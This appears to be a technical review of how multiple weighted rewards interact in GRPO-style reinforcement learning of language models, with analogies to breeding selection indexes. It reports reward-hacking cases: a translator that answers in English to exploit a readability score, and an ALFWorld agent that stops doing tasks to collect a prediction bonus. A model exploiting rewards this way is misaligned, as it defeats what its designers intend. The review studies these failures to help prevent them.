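b = P⁻¹·G·v

P holds the variances and covariances of the measurements, and G holds the covariances between the measurements and the breeding values. Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, lists what a breeder must know to calculate b: the traits' economic values, standard deviations, correlations, heritabilities and genetic correlations. Breeders still use the formula. For example, *Integrating multivariate selection indices with weighted rank aggregation* uses it to pick drought-tolerant poplars.

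If the traits are uncorrelated, each weight reduces to the economic value times the heritability. Two traits worth the same per unit, with heritabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, get weights in the ratio of five to one. The index needs G as well as P because P alone would let a trait with little heritable variation dominate selection, like the noise reward in the earlier example.

Van der Werf (2005), in *Genetic change of multiple traits*, gives an example from beef cattle. Body weight has a standard deviation of 17 kg and a heritability of 0.40. Daily feed intake has a standard deviation of 2 kg and a heritability of 0.25. Their genetic correlation is 0.5, and the correlation between their measurements is 0.2. With economic values of +1 for body weight and −4 for feed intake, the index weights are 0.331 and −0.218.

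If the chosen parents average one standard deviation above the mean on the index, their offspring gain 6.68 kg in body weight, and the improvement is worth $5.55 per animal. Using +1 and −4 directly as weights on the measurements would yield $5.13.

Feed intake rises by 0.28 kg a day in this example, although the breeder wants it to fall. As with helpfulness, this happens because the goals conflict and one has a larger product of weight and spread. Heavier cattle tend to eat more, and the trait's weight times the spread of its breeding values is 10.8 for body weight and 4 for feed intake. Feed intake would rise even if the breeder could see the true breeding values. Van der Werf's formula for the change in each trait is the best-of-n formula with the breeder's selection intensity in place of M_n.

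Breeders often first estimate each animal's breeding value for every trait, using all the measurements and records of relatives, then multiply the estimates by the traits' economic values and add them up. The first step accounts for noise, because the variance of the estimates equals the true genetic variance times the squared accuracy. When a trait is hard to measure, the estimates for different animals lie close together, so the trait has little influence on the ranking even if its economic value is high. Van der Werf gives feed intake as an example. Rescaling all the estimates to the same variance would undo this and give the worst-measured traits as much spread as the best.

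Brennan makes a similar separation in testing, calculating one set of effective weights for true differences between examinees and another for measurement error. In an illustrative exam with 100 multiple-choice questions and four free-response questions, the free-response part supplies 42% of the true variance but 68% of the error variance. This hardly matters here because error makes up less than 7% of the variance of the total score, but it could matter a great deal if the total were noisier.

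### Where the analogy stops

Applying a rating formula doesn't change the schools. Once Colorado has a year's scores, the effective weights for that year are fixed, and any later change comes from what schools and pupils do. Best-of-n doesn't change the model either. But each training step changes the model, so the variances and correlations may differ in the next batch of answers, and effective weights calculated from the first batch may no longer apply.

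Breeding is closer to training because the selected animals or plants produce the next generation. *Evaluating genomic selection and speed breeding for Fusarium head blight resistance* simulates a wheat breeding programme that recalculates both covariance matrices every year for the current population. But breeders can also count on a parent to pass on half of its breeding value, and language models have no equivalent rule. Every answer depends on the same parameters, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of others, including some that the model has never generated.

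## What changes when selection is repeated over a training run?

Within one step of reinforcement learning, the advantage has the same role as selection in best-of-n, and the same formulas apply. But noise tends to average out in the gradient that training follows, and the effective weights can change from one step to the next.

### What a GRPO advantage is correlated with

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove how closely the advantage A follows each reward in a plain sum R_1 + ... + R_K, in the limit of very large groups:

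Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ·σ_i)

Here σ_i is the spread of reward R_i, σ is the spread of the total, and X_i is the sum of R_i's covariances with the other rewards. The advantage is a rescaled total, so the right-hand side is the reward's correlation with the total. This correlation also determined the reward's gain under best-of-n. For a weighted sum, we replace R_i with w_i·r_i.

The paper's example has two uncorrelated rewards with spreads of 1 and 5. Their total has a spread of √26, or 5.10, so their correlations with the total are 1/5.10 = 0.20 and 5/5.10 = 0.98. The effective weights are the squares of these correlations, 4% and 96%.

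Ichihara and colleagues conclude that the advantage correlates more strongly with rewards that vary more. This holds when the rewards are uncorrelated and have equal nominal weights. Otherwise it can fail, as it did for the dean's staff ratings, where two scores that rose and fell together outweighed a third with the same variance. In practice, a group has perhaps eight answers, so the correlations also differ by chance from group to group.

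### Dividing by the spread of the total

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. This doesn't change the relative influence of the rewards within a group, because the division multiplies all the group's advantages by the same positive number, and correlations don't depend on scale. Ichihara and colleagues derive the same correlation for Dr. GRPO.

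The division does matter between groups. Liu and colleagues object to it because it gives extra weight to prompts on which the rewards hardly vary, such as very easy and very hard ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the effect for a single right-or-wrong reward. The update for a prompt points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, and its length is proportional to σ under GRPO and to σ² under Dr. GRPO. With eight answers, σ is 0.50 if four are right and 0.33 if only one is. Other things being equal, the update for the evenly split group is therefore 1.5 times as long as the update for the other group under GRPO, and 2.3 times as long under Dr. GRPO.

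When there is more than one reward, this changes the balance between them over a whole batch. Suppose the total reward is correctness plus a very small reward for brevity. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, correctness is constant and brevity alone determines the advantages. Dr. GRPO leaves those advantages tiny, but GRPO scales them up to the same size as in any other group. Bay and Yearick calculate that for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong, so a brevity reward with almost no nominal weight could determine the advantages in nearly half of the groups.

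The division also discards the size of the rewards. *GRPO's Main Flaw* (Cesista, 2025) compares a group with rewards of −1, 0 and 1 to one with rewards of −5, 0 and 5. Both get the same advantages, although the second group's rewards separate good answers from bad ones much more clearly. Cesista considers this a problem for agents that collect rewards from several tasks in one run.

### Noise doesn't turn the expected gradient

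Ichihara and colleagues take their theorem to mean that GRPO optimises the high-variance rewards and ignores the others. A reward's correlation with the advantage isn't enough to show that. In their example with spreads of 1 and 5, both rewards are random numbers unrelated to the answer, so a model can't learn anything from either.

What a model learns on average depends on the gradient of the expected total. A standard identity gives the gradient for any reward r and any baseline b that doesn't depend on the answer:

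gradient of E[r] = E[(r − b)·∇log π(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Expectations add up, so the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients:

gradient of E[S] = w_1·(gradient of E[r_1]) + ... + w_K·(gradient of E[r_K])

If a reward is pure noise, its expected value is the same for every answer, so its expected gradient is zero. It doesn't change the expected direction of the update, however large its variance.

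Noise makes each update less precise. Suppose that in the example the reward with a spread of 1 is real and the one with a spread of 5 is noise. The total has 26 times the variance of the real reward, so estimating the gradient equally well takes about 26 times as many answers. Under GRPO, the noise also makes the expected step about five times shorter, because the advantage is divided by 5.10 instead of 1. A higher learning rate would restore the step's length but also enlarge the random error. If the noise is stronger on some prompts than on others, it can also change the average direction over a batch, because GRPO takes shorter steps on the noisier prompts.

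One of the paper's own experiments shows the difference between noise and misdirection. It uses a multi-armed bandit, a standard test problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with random payoffs. There are 50 options, each with its own average payoff μ, and three rewards:

- The first is μ plus noise with a standard deviation of 10.
- The second is μ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, minus a tenth of the first reward.
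- The third is μ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

GRPO and Dr. GRPO raised the second and third rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO, which divides each reward by its own spread before adding them up, raised all three. GRPO was learning slowly about all three rewards, rather than pursuing the first and noisiest one at the expense of the others. The expected rewards are μ, 0.9μ and μ, so all three rank the options identically, and a learner can't raise the expected first reward without raising the expected third by exactly as much.

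The noise is large enough to explain this. When a learner still picks every option equally often, real differences between options contribute a standard deviation of about 2.9 to the total reward, while noise contributes 9.1. Dividing each reward by its own spread shrinks the noisiest reward most, so the contribution from real differences falls to about 1.6 and the contribution from noise to 0.7. This raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.3 to 2.3.

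A reward that really depends on the answer does have a gradient, and its spread limits how long that gradient can be. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the identity above, with the average reward as the baseline, gives

length of the gradient of E[r] ≤ sd(r)·√E[|∇log π(y)|²]

The square root depends on the model, not the reward, so a dimension's effect on the parameters is at most proportional to its weight times its spread. A dimension that hardly varies must therefore have a small effect. One that varies a lot may have a large effect, or none if the variation is noise.

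### Low variance slows learning

Razin and colleagues prove a related limit on the speed of learning from a single reward model. They consider the time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, and show that it is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is taken over the untrained model's answers to each prompt and averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Low variance makes the gradient small at the start, and the main difficulty is to rule out that the gradient then grows quickly. The researchers do this by showing that the higher derivatives are small as well.

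The bound holds for both the true reward and the score used in training, however accurate the reward model is. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the reward model orders correctly. A reward model can order every pair correctly and still give almost the same score to every answer the language model is likely to write. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, the paper proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one can raise the true reward quickly.

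For a weighted sum, the theorem concerns the variance of the total. If the total hardly varies, every dimension improves slowly. If one dimension makes the total vary a lot, the theorem gives no useful bound for the others, but the limit on each dimension's gradient still applies.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model (Pythia-2.8B) and used a strong existing reward model as the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They built five imperfect reward models, which correctly ordered 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. After normalization to a common scale, the variances of these five ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth was a copy of the true reward with the scores for half of the prompts divided by 1,000, so it was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11.

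The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26. The imperfect models lost this advantage with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under them and could fall through reward hacking.

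After one epoch, the variance of the six reward models had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. In four further comparisons with a one-billion-parameter model, the correlations were weaker, ranging from 0.66 to 0.94 for the training score and from 0.26 to 0.41 for the true reward. Variance is therefore a good predictor of how fast the training score rises, but a much less reliable predictor of how fast the true reward rises.

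The result for the perfectly accurate model also depends on the training method. The experiment used RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by each group's standard deviation, which would largely cancel the effect of dividing the scores by 1,000.

A second set of experiments used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train language models of up to about 3 billion. The 8-billion-parameter reward model's scores had a variance of 0.60 on answers from one version of Llama-3.2-1B and 0.30 on answers from the instruction-tuned version. For each of the three language models with about one billion parameters, a different reward model produced the largest true improvement, though one of these leads was within the margin of error. For all three with about 3 billion, the same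 reward model produced the largest true improvement. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six language models, and training with it raised its own score the most in every case but never produced the largest true improvement. It was also the least accurate reward model on the language models' own answers.

### How the effective weights drift

Exponential weighting gives a simple, idealised model of how the effective weights change during a run, with the selection strength τ rising steadily over time. Suppose format and correctness are independent yes-or-no rewards, each with a nominal weight of 0.5. At the start, half of the answers have the right format and 2% are correct.

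| Strength of selection τ | Right format | Correct | Effective weight of format | Effective weight of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 93% | 7% |
| 4 | 88% | 13% | 48% | 52% |
| 8 | 98% | 53% | 7% | 93% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 89% | 2% | 98% |

Format improves first and then saturates, after which nearly all the variance comes from correctness. Someone who measured the effective weights only at the start would conclude that this run trains almost only format.

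In this idealised run, the format reward doesn't slow the gains in correctness. Selection multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor with or without a format reward, and the odds of the right format grow at the same rate. Format reaches a high success rate first only because its odds are higher at the start. Under GRPO, however, the format reward would slow the gains in correctness. At the start, it makes the standard deviation of the total reward 3.7 times what it would be with correctness alone, so the first steps towards correctness are 3.7 times shorter. If training stops early, this delay can make it look as though the correctness reward had no effect.

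In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools and recorded the order in which it learned its rewards. They used GRPO with equal weights on a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Correctness rose first and levelled off around step 25 to 30. Format stayed near zero until then, then began to rise quickly, so format is not always the easy reward. Correctness may have risen first because its range was six times as wide, which would give it more influence, or because format varied little while nearly every answer failed it. The run can't separate these two explanations.

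The same paper argues that a reward which has levelled off can still do harm, because its remaining fluctuations mix with the signal from rewards the model is still learning. In its example with four answers, the first reward is close to its maximum and fluctuates by 0.03, while the second reward is 0.04 for the first answer and zero for the others. The first answer is 0.03 above average on the second reward but happens to be 0.03 below average on the first, so its advantage is zero. The second answer gets an advantage of +1.63 only because of a lucky fluctuation in the first reward.

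If such fluctuations are pure noise, they add random error to the update but don't bias its direction, because they will favour the first answer in other groups as often as they hurt it here. This error matters most when the real signal is as small as in this example. He et al., however, say that such fluctuations do bias the direction.

Fluctuations in a nearly saturated reward can also be real. If 98% of answers have the right format, about 15% of groups of eight still contain at least one that doesn't, and in those groups format has a spread of 0.33 or more. Format therefore has no influence in most groups and a strong influence in a few. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that under per-reward normalization, a reward near its upper limit keeps substantial influence as long as it varies within groups. The paper's remedy is to reduce a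 reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum.

### When a correct answer gets a negative advantage

An answer's advantage is negative whenever its total is below the group's average, even if the answer is correct. Suppose a correct answer earns g more points than a wrong one, after weighting, and a fraction p of the group is correct. A correct answer then has a negative advantage if

its shortfall on the other rewards > g·(1 − p)

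where the shortfall is how far its weighted score on those rewards lies below the group's average. When most answers are wrong, the right-hand side is large and correctness protects the answer. As p approaches one, the protection disappears.

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, study this problem in models that write mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step. Their reward adds three parts with equal weights: +1 for a valid proof or −1 for an invalid one, a score between −1 and 1 for length, and another between −1 and 1 for avoiding repetition. The table below shows an invented group of four proofs with rewards on those scales. The last column gives the advantages if A and C had been invalid and nothing else had changed.

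| | Valid | Length | Repetition | Total | Advantage | Advantage if only B is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof A | +1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 | +1.16 | +0.33 |
| Proof B | +1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.94 | +1.00 |
| Proof C | +1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 | +0.83 | −1.67 |
| Proof D | −1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −1.05 | +0.33 |

GRPO discourages proof B, which is valid but long and repetitive, almost as strongly as D, which is invalid. B falls 1.35 below the group mean on length and repetition. Because three of the four proofs are valid, B's weighted validity reward is only 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 above the mean. If B were the only valid proof, that figure would be 1.5 and B would get the highest advantage in the group, but A and D would also get positive advantages despite both being invalid.

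Yan and colleagues state that some correct answer has a negative advantage if and only if the correct answers have a lower average total than the group as a whole. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the table, the valid proofs average 1.97 and the whole group 1.65, yet B's advantage is negative. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, give another counterexample, in which three of six answers are correct and a length penalty reduces their rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong answers stay at 0. The group's average is 0.255, so the advantage of the longest correct answer drops from +1 to −0.18. (The paper prints −0.17, which uses a slightly different standard deviation.)

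Li and colleagues regard negative advantages for long correct answers as the root cause of the accuracy models lose when trained to be brief. These advantages follow from the weighted sum and can shift probability towards short correct answers. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. It is one if brevity was meant only to break ties between correct answers, since no fixed weight on a widely varying length reward guarantees that.

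Yan and colleagues measured the drop in performance for a prover with 8 billion parameters. Trained with GRPO on validity alone, it solved 84.8% of the problems in MiniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems, and 27 of the 644 university-level problems in PutnamBench. With the three-part reward, its outputs became shorter and less repetitive, but it solved only 83.2% of MiniF2F and 24 problems in PutnamBench. They then let validity alone determine the sign of the advantage on hard problems, with the other rewards affecting only its size. That version solved 85.3% of MiniF2F and 31 problems in PutnamBench, and its outputs were still shorter than with validity alone.

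Protecting correct proofs may not be the only cause of the improvement. Especially hard problems made up 30% of the last version's training dataset, compared with 20% for the other two. The last version also learns from groups in which every proof fails, because it gives all of those proofs negative advantages, whereas GRPO with validity alone learns nothing from those groups.

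## What have controlled training experiments found?

When one reward rises during training and another stalls or falls, a difference in spread is only one possible cause. The rising reward may be easier to improve because a small change in behaviour is enough. The model may also be able to exploit it, scoring highly without doing what the designer wanted. These causes often occur together. For example, a yes-or-no reward that the model already earns half the time is easy to raise and has the largest spread a yes-or-no reward can have.

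The bandit experiment in the previous section, run with five random seeds, isolates the effect of spread because all three of its rewards favoured the same options. Experiments on language models are harder to interpret because they usually mix the three causes.

### Translations in the wrong language

Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters (Sarashina, Qwen and Llama) to translate English into Japanese, using two equally weighted rewards. BLEURT is a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference translation, and jReadability scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. A separate automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training. They then repeated the experiment for Chinese with Qwen and Llama, using a readability score called TRank. The table shows the results for Llama.

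| Llama, 3 billion parameters | Japanese: accuracy (BLEURT) | Japanese: readability | Japanese: win rate | Chinese: accuracy (BLEURT) | Chinese: output not in Chinese | Chinese: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% | 0.69 | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% | 0.62 | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% | 0.60 | 70.7% | 28.3% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% | 0.71 | 5.6% | 71.7% |

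Under GRPO, Llama learned to stop translating. One of its "Japanese" outputs was a simplified English version of the source sentence, which scored 0.99 on readability and 0.57 on accuracy, a total of 1.56. The MO-GRPO model translated the same sentence into Japanese and scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. The readability score penalizes difficult Japanese words, and English text has none. The English output's accuracy score, measured by BLEURT, was only 0.12 lower, so it scored higher on the sum the researchers had chosen.

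Readability also varied more than accuracy, with a standard deviation 2.2 to 3.4 times that of BLEURT across the test sentences, depending on the model and type of text. Training depends on the spread across translations of the same sentence, which may differ from this. But a threefold difference in spread can't by itself make accuracy fall. By the earlier formula for correlated rewards, the gain in accuracy is then proportional to 1 + 3ρ, so accuracy falls only if the correlation ρ is below −1/3.

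Ichihara and colleagues tracked this correlation during training with MO-GRPO and found it was negative, though far from −1. MO-GRPO gives both rewards the same spread, so the expression becomes 1 + ρ, which can't be negative. Accuracy didn't fall in any of the MO-GRPO translation runs.

MO-GRPO also removes the incentive to switch languages. Suppose half of the answers in a group are in English and half in Japanese, with the scores given above. The English answers lead by 0.59 on readability and trail by 0.12 on accuracy. Dividing each reward by its own spread makes these two gaps equal in size, so they cancel. Other differences between the answers then determine which ones training reinforces. The gaps cancel in any mix of English and Japanese answers.

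In another experiment, the researchers repaired the reward by giving a TRank score of 10 to any output that a language detector classified as non-Chinese. Lower scores mean easier text, and Llama's Chinese translations averaged −2.44 before training. With this penalty, the share of non-Chinese output under GRPO was 1.2% instead of 68.7%. Accuracy was 0.70, slightly higher than before training, and the win rate was 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0% with the same penalty.

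This result separates exploitability from spread, because the penalty increased the spread of the readability reward by moving scores much further apart in groups with outputs in both languages. If a large spread were enough to cause the damage, the penalty should have made it worse. Even without the penalty, TRank's standard deviation was 11 to 24 times that of BLEURT on literary, social media and speech texts. Spread still contributed to the original failure, since MO-GRPO avoided it without any penalty. The exploit let wrong-language output get a higher readability reward, and the large scale of that reward made the gain bigger than the loss in accuracy.

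Ordinary weights can also keep a model from exploiting one reward, as MO-GRPO does. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and variance once, on data from 2021, and normalized the rewards with these fixed values throughout training. Dividing a reward by a constant is the same as changing its weight. The model trained this way didn't exploit the readability reward either, although MO-GRPO performed slightly better. This is direct evidence against the claim that the most variable reward dominates whatever its weight. Fixed constants suit some texts better than others, however. The standard deviation of Llama's BLEURT scores, for example, was twice as large on social media posts as on speech.

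Larger groups made the imbalance worse under GRPO. When the researchers raised the group size for Sarashina from two to six translations per sentence, final readability rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and final accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64. With groups of two, both scores had improved on their pre-training values of 0.70 and 0.66. The true spread of a reward doesn't depend on group size, so the extra samples probably let training move further in the direction that the total reward favoured.

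The effect was weaker in larger models. Under GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers became more readable without becoming less accurate, and the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell only from 0.59 to 0.57. However, the Llama model already scored 0.89 on readability before training, about as high as the smaller one after it had learned to write English, so it may have been answering partly in English from the start.

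All the translation scores are automatic, and the tables give one figure per model and method, with no range over seeds. The judge's preferences are also hard to interpret. For Qwen, the judge preferred MO-GRPO's Japanese translations to the original model's in 88.8% of cases, although accuracy was unchanged and readability rose by only 0.01. Its preferences must reflect something these averages don't capture.

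### Two rewards in conflict

Ichihara and colleagues also trained Qwen and Llama to follow general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. One reward came from RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model that tends to prefer long answers. The other was highest when an answer's length was within 10% of a reference answer's.

| | Qwen: reward model | Qwen: length reward | Llama: reward model | Llama: length reward |
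|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.55 | 0.42 | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| Dr. GRPO | 6.24 | 0.34 | 5.90 | 0.34 |
| MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 | 5.28 | 0.42 |

GRPO and Dr. GRPO raised the reward model's score but did worse on the length reward, as we'd expect if the reward model's scores vary more. The length reward always lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5.

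MO-GRPO hardly changed either score. When two rewards have equal spread, each one's gain, measured in its own standard deviations, is proportional to √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between them. This factor is 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards but only 0.22 if ρ is −0.9, so equalising two strongly opposed rewards mostly cancels them out. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying close to the original model as the best outcome when both rewards matter. But a designer could get the same outcome by not training, and the test had no independent measure of quality, so we can't tell from it which model people would prefer.

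### Lowering the weight of a length reward

Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on competition mathematics for 500 steps. They used one yes-or-no reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the nominal weight of the correctness reward at 1 and varied the weight of the length reward. The table shows the results for GRPO. Before training, over-long answers were more common on AIME, a mathematics competition, than on any other test.

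| Weight of length reward | Accuracy, average of five tests | Over-long answers, average of five tests | Accuracy on AIME | Over-long answers on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.0% | 54.2% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| 1.0 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.75 | 67.8% | 1.0% | 51.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 0.9% | 52.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 68.8% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 4.9% |

Reducing the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made almost no difference to response length. Liu and colleagues argue that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often maximizes the easier one regardless of the weights, unless the weights differ enough to compensate. They cite the training curves of a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its length reward was close to the maximum after about 100 steps, while correctness temporarily fell. This happened under both GRPO and GDPO. GDPO gives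 the two rewards equal spread in any group where both vary, so a larger spread can't fully explain why the length reward rose so early.

The final results have a simpler explanation, though. An over-long answer loses the length reward, so it raises the expected total only if the extra length increases the probability of a correct answer by more than the length reward's weight. That means more than 50 percentage points at a weight of 0.5, and more than 25 at a weight of 0.25. At a weight of 1, an over-long answer can never raise the expected total.

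The benefit of length seems to be much smaller. On AIME, eliminating nearly all over-long answers at a weight of 1 lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points, though training on correctness may have hidden part of the loss. So at all four weights, short answers gave the higher expected total reward on most problems, regardless of how hard they were to learn. Over-long answers on AIME clearly increased only at the lowest weight, where a longer answer can most easily raise the total reward. Even that increase, from 2.1% to 4.9%, amounts to only about 13 of the 480 sampled answers (16 for each of 30 problems).

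A reward's weight times its spread describes how strongly training pushes on it at a given moment. The final behaviour after a long run also depends on the rate at which the rewards trade off against each other. Halving a reward's weight may delay when it saturates without changing the final behaviour.

### What removing the standard deviation did

Liu and colleagues also tested GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, using a task from *ToolRL* (2025), a paper on reward design for tool use. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. They averaged the results over five runs.

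| | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |

The difference in ranges doesn't by itself explain why the version without the division never learned the format. Standard GRPO used the same two rewards with the same ranges, and the division doesn't change their relative influence within a group. If only each reward's share of the variance within a group mattered, both versions would learn the format equally well.

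The explanation must therefore involve how much each group counts in the overall update. In one group, four answers might be equally correct, but only one has the right format. In another, all the answers might have the same format, but one scores 3 on correctness and the others score −3.

| | Advantage of the best answer, with the division | Advantage of the best answer, without the division |
|---|---|---|
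| Only format varies | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| Only correctness varies | 1.73 | 4.5 |

The division gives the group used to train format as much weight as the group used to train correctness, whose advantages would otherwise be six times as large. The signal for format was also rare at first. If 5% of answers have the right format, more than 80% of groups of four contain no correctly formatted answer.

When Liu and colleagues removed the division, the correctness reward rose higher than under standard GRPO, but the format reward never improved. They conclude that removing the division can make training unstable, but their curves suggest instead that the format reward was neglected. The relative size of the groups may not be the only cause, because removing the division also changes the size of advantages relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

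*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that the size of the updates matters. The method keeps GRPO's centred total but divides it by the square root of the sum of all pairwise correlations between the rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. This again changes only the scale of each group's advantages and leaves the relative influence of the rewards within a group the same.

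In one experiment, four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters were trained to write code with seven rewards, using either GRPO or an alternative method. The alternative gave every model a higher average pass rate on four tests, by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. On the 228 test problems from the same source as the training data, the largest model solved 24.1% with the alternative and 15.8% with GRPO. The smallest model solved nine problems instead of seven, a difference that could easily be chance.

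Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, independently repeated part of the tool-calling experiment, with five runs per method. With GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's format started to improve only around step 25, which matches the order He and colleagues observed in the run described earlier. With GDPO, format improved sooner. GDPO's normalization doesn't make the format easier to produce, so this comparison suggests that the delay came from the rewards' scales rather than from the difficulty of the format.

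The delay had little effect on how well the models called tools. Average accuracy on three types of test question was 70.4% with GRPO and 71.9% with GDPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it was 80.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.4 points. Montero and colleagues didn't include the version without the division, so their experiment doesn't test the result of 0% correct format.

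### A small bonus that took over

Removing the division had the opposite effect in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026). Wang, an independent researcher, trained agents on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Completing a task earned a reward of 10, and failing earned 0. At each step, the agent also predicted a few features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and received a bonus equal to 0.1 times the change in its prediction score since the previous step. These bonuses could total at most 0.1 per attempt, a hundredth of the reward for success.

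The table gives average success rates near the end of training for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.

| Rewards and training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Task reward only, GRPO | 49.5% |
| Task reward and prediction bonus, GRPO | 1.0% |
| The same, with the bonus ten times smaller | 1.0% |
| Task reward and random bonus with the same variance, GRPO | 23.4% |
| Task reward and prediction bonus, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
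| Task reward and prediction bonus, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Task reward only, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |

The collapse came from groups in which every attempt failed. The task reward is constant in these groups, so nearly all the remaining variation comes from the bonus (apart from a small penalty for invalid actions). The division scales up even small differences, as it did with the tiny brevity reward described earlier, so making the bonus ten times smaller didn't help. In these groups, advantages reached 5 to 9 in either direction with the division, but only about 0.1 without it.

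An agent can predict its surroundings most easily by doing very little. As training reinforced predictable behaviour, more attempts failed, which left more groups in which only the bonus mattered. Wang found that a collapsed model with 1.7 billion parameters visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It also took fewer invalid actions.

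The same arithmetic applies to the tool-calling and ALFWorld results, although they look contradictory. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies any reward that still varies when the main reward doesn't. In the tool-calling task, this probably included the reward for following the format, which the designers wanted the model to learn. In ALFWorld, it was a bonus that the agent could collect without doing the task.

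The random bonus separates the effect of spread from that of exploitability more directly than the translation experiments do. It varied as much as the prediction bonus, but the agent couldn't influence it. Success collapsed to zero only with a bonus that the agent could exploit. With the random bonus, success was 26 points lower than with the task reward alone but never fell to zero during the 150 training steps, which fits the earlier analysis of noise.

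Even a reward that keeps varying and that the agent can influence doesn't always cause a collapse. Wang tested two such bonuses separately. The agent's success rate was 28.1% with a bonus for improving at prediction and 44.3% with one for recalling earlier information. Both rates were below the 49.5% of the matching run without a bonus, but neither agent stopped solving tasks.

Most of these comparisons used a single seed, and success rates with the task reward alone ranged from 39.1% to 51.6% across three seeds, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. The collapse is well supported because it also happened with a second seed, with models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and with groups of 4, 8 and 16. It happened again on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where success was 60.4% with the task reward alone, 1.0% with the bonus, and 59.4% with the bonus but without the division.

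Ease may affect how soon the collapse comes. Before the runs, Wang predicted that the smallest model would collapse first and the largest last. The smallest reached zero success first, at step 30, but the largest followed at step 65, before the middle one at step 85. Wang revised the explanation to a race between learning the task and learning to be predictable, with the largest model faster at both, but three models are too few to test this.

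## What happens when the reward dimensions are learned from human preferences?

When a reward comes from a reward model, as helpfulness usually does, its spread depends on the ratings, the raters and the loss function used in training. A designer who gives two learned rewards equal weights may therefore give them very unequal influence without knowing it.

### One model with several scores

A multi-attribute reward model is a language model whose final layer has several heads, each of which scores an answer on one attribute. Developers collect ratings of each answer on these attributes and train the heads to minimise the squared difference between scores and ratings. They then need a rule for combining the scores into a total.

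NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are an early example. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people rate 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last four attributes together explained 73% of the variance in helpfulness, so the five were far from independent.

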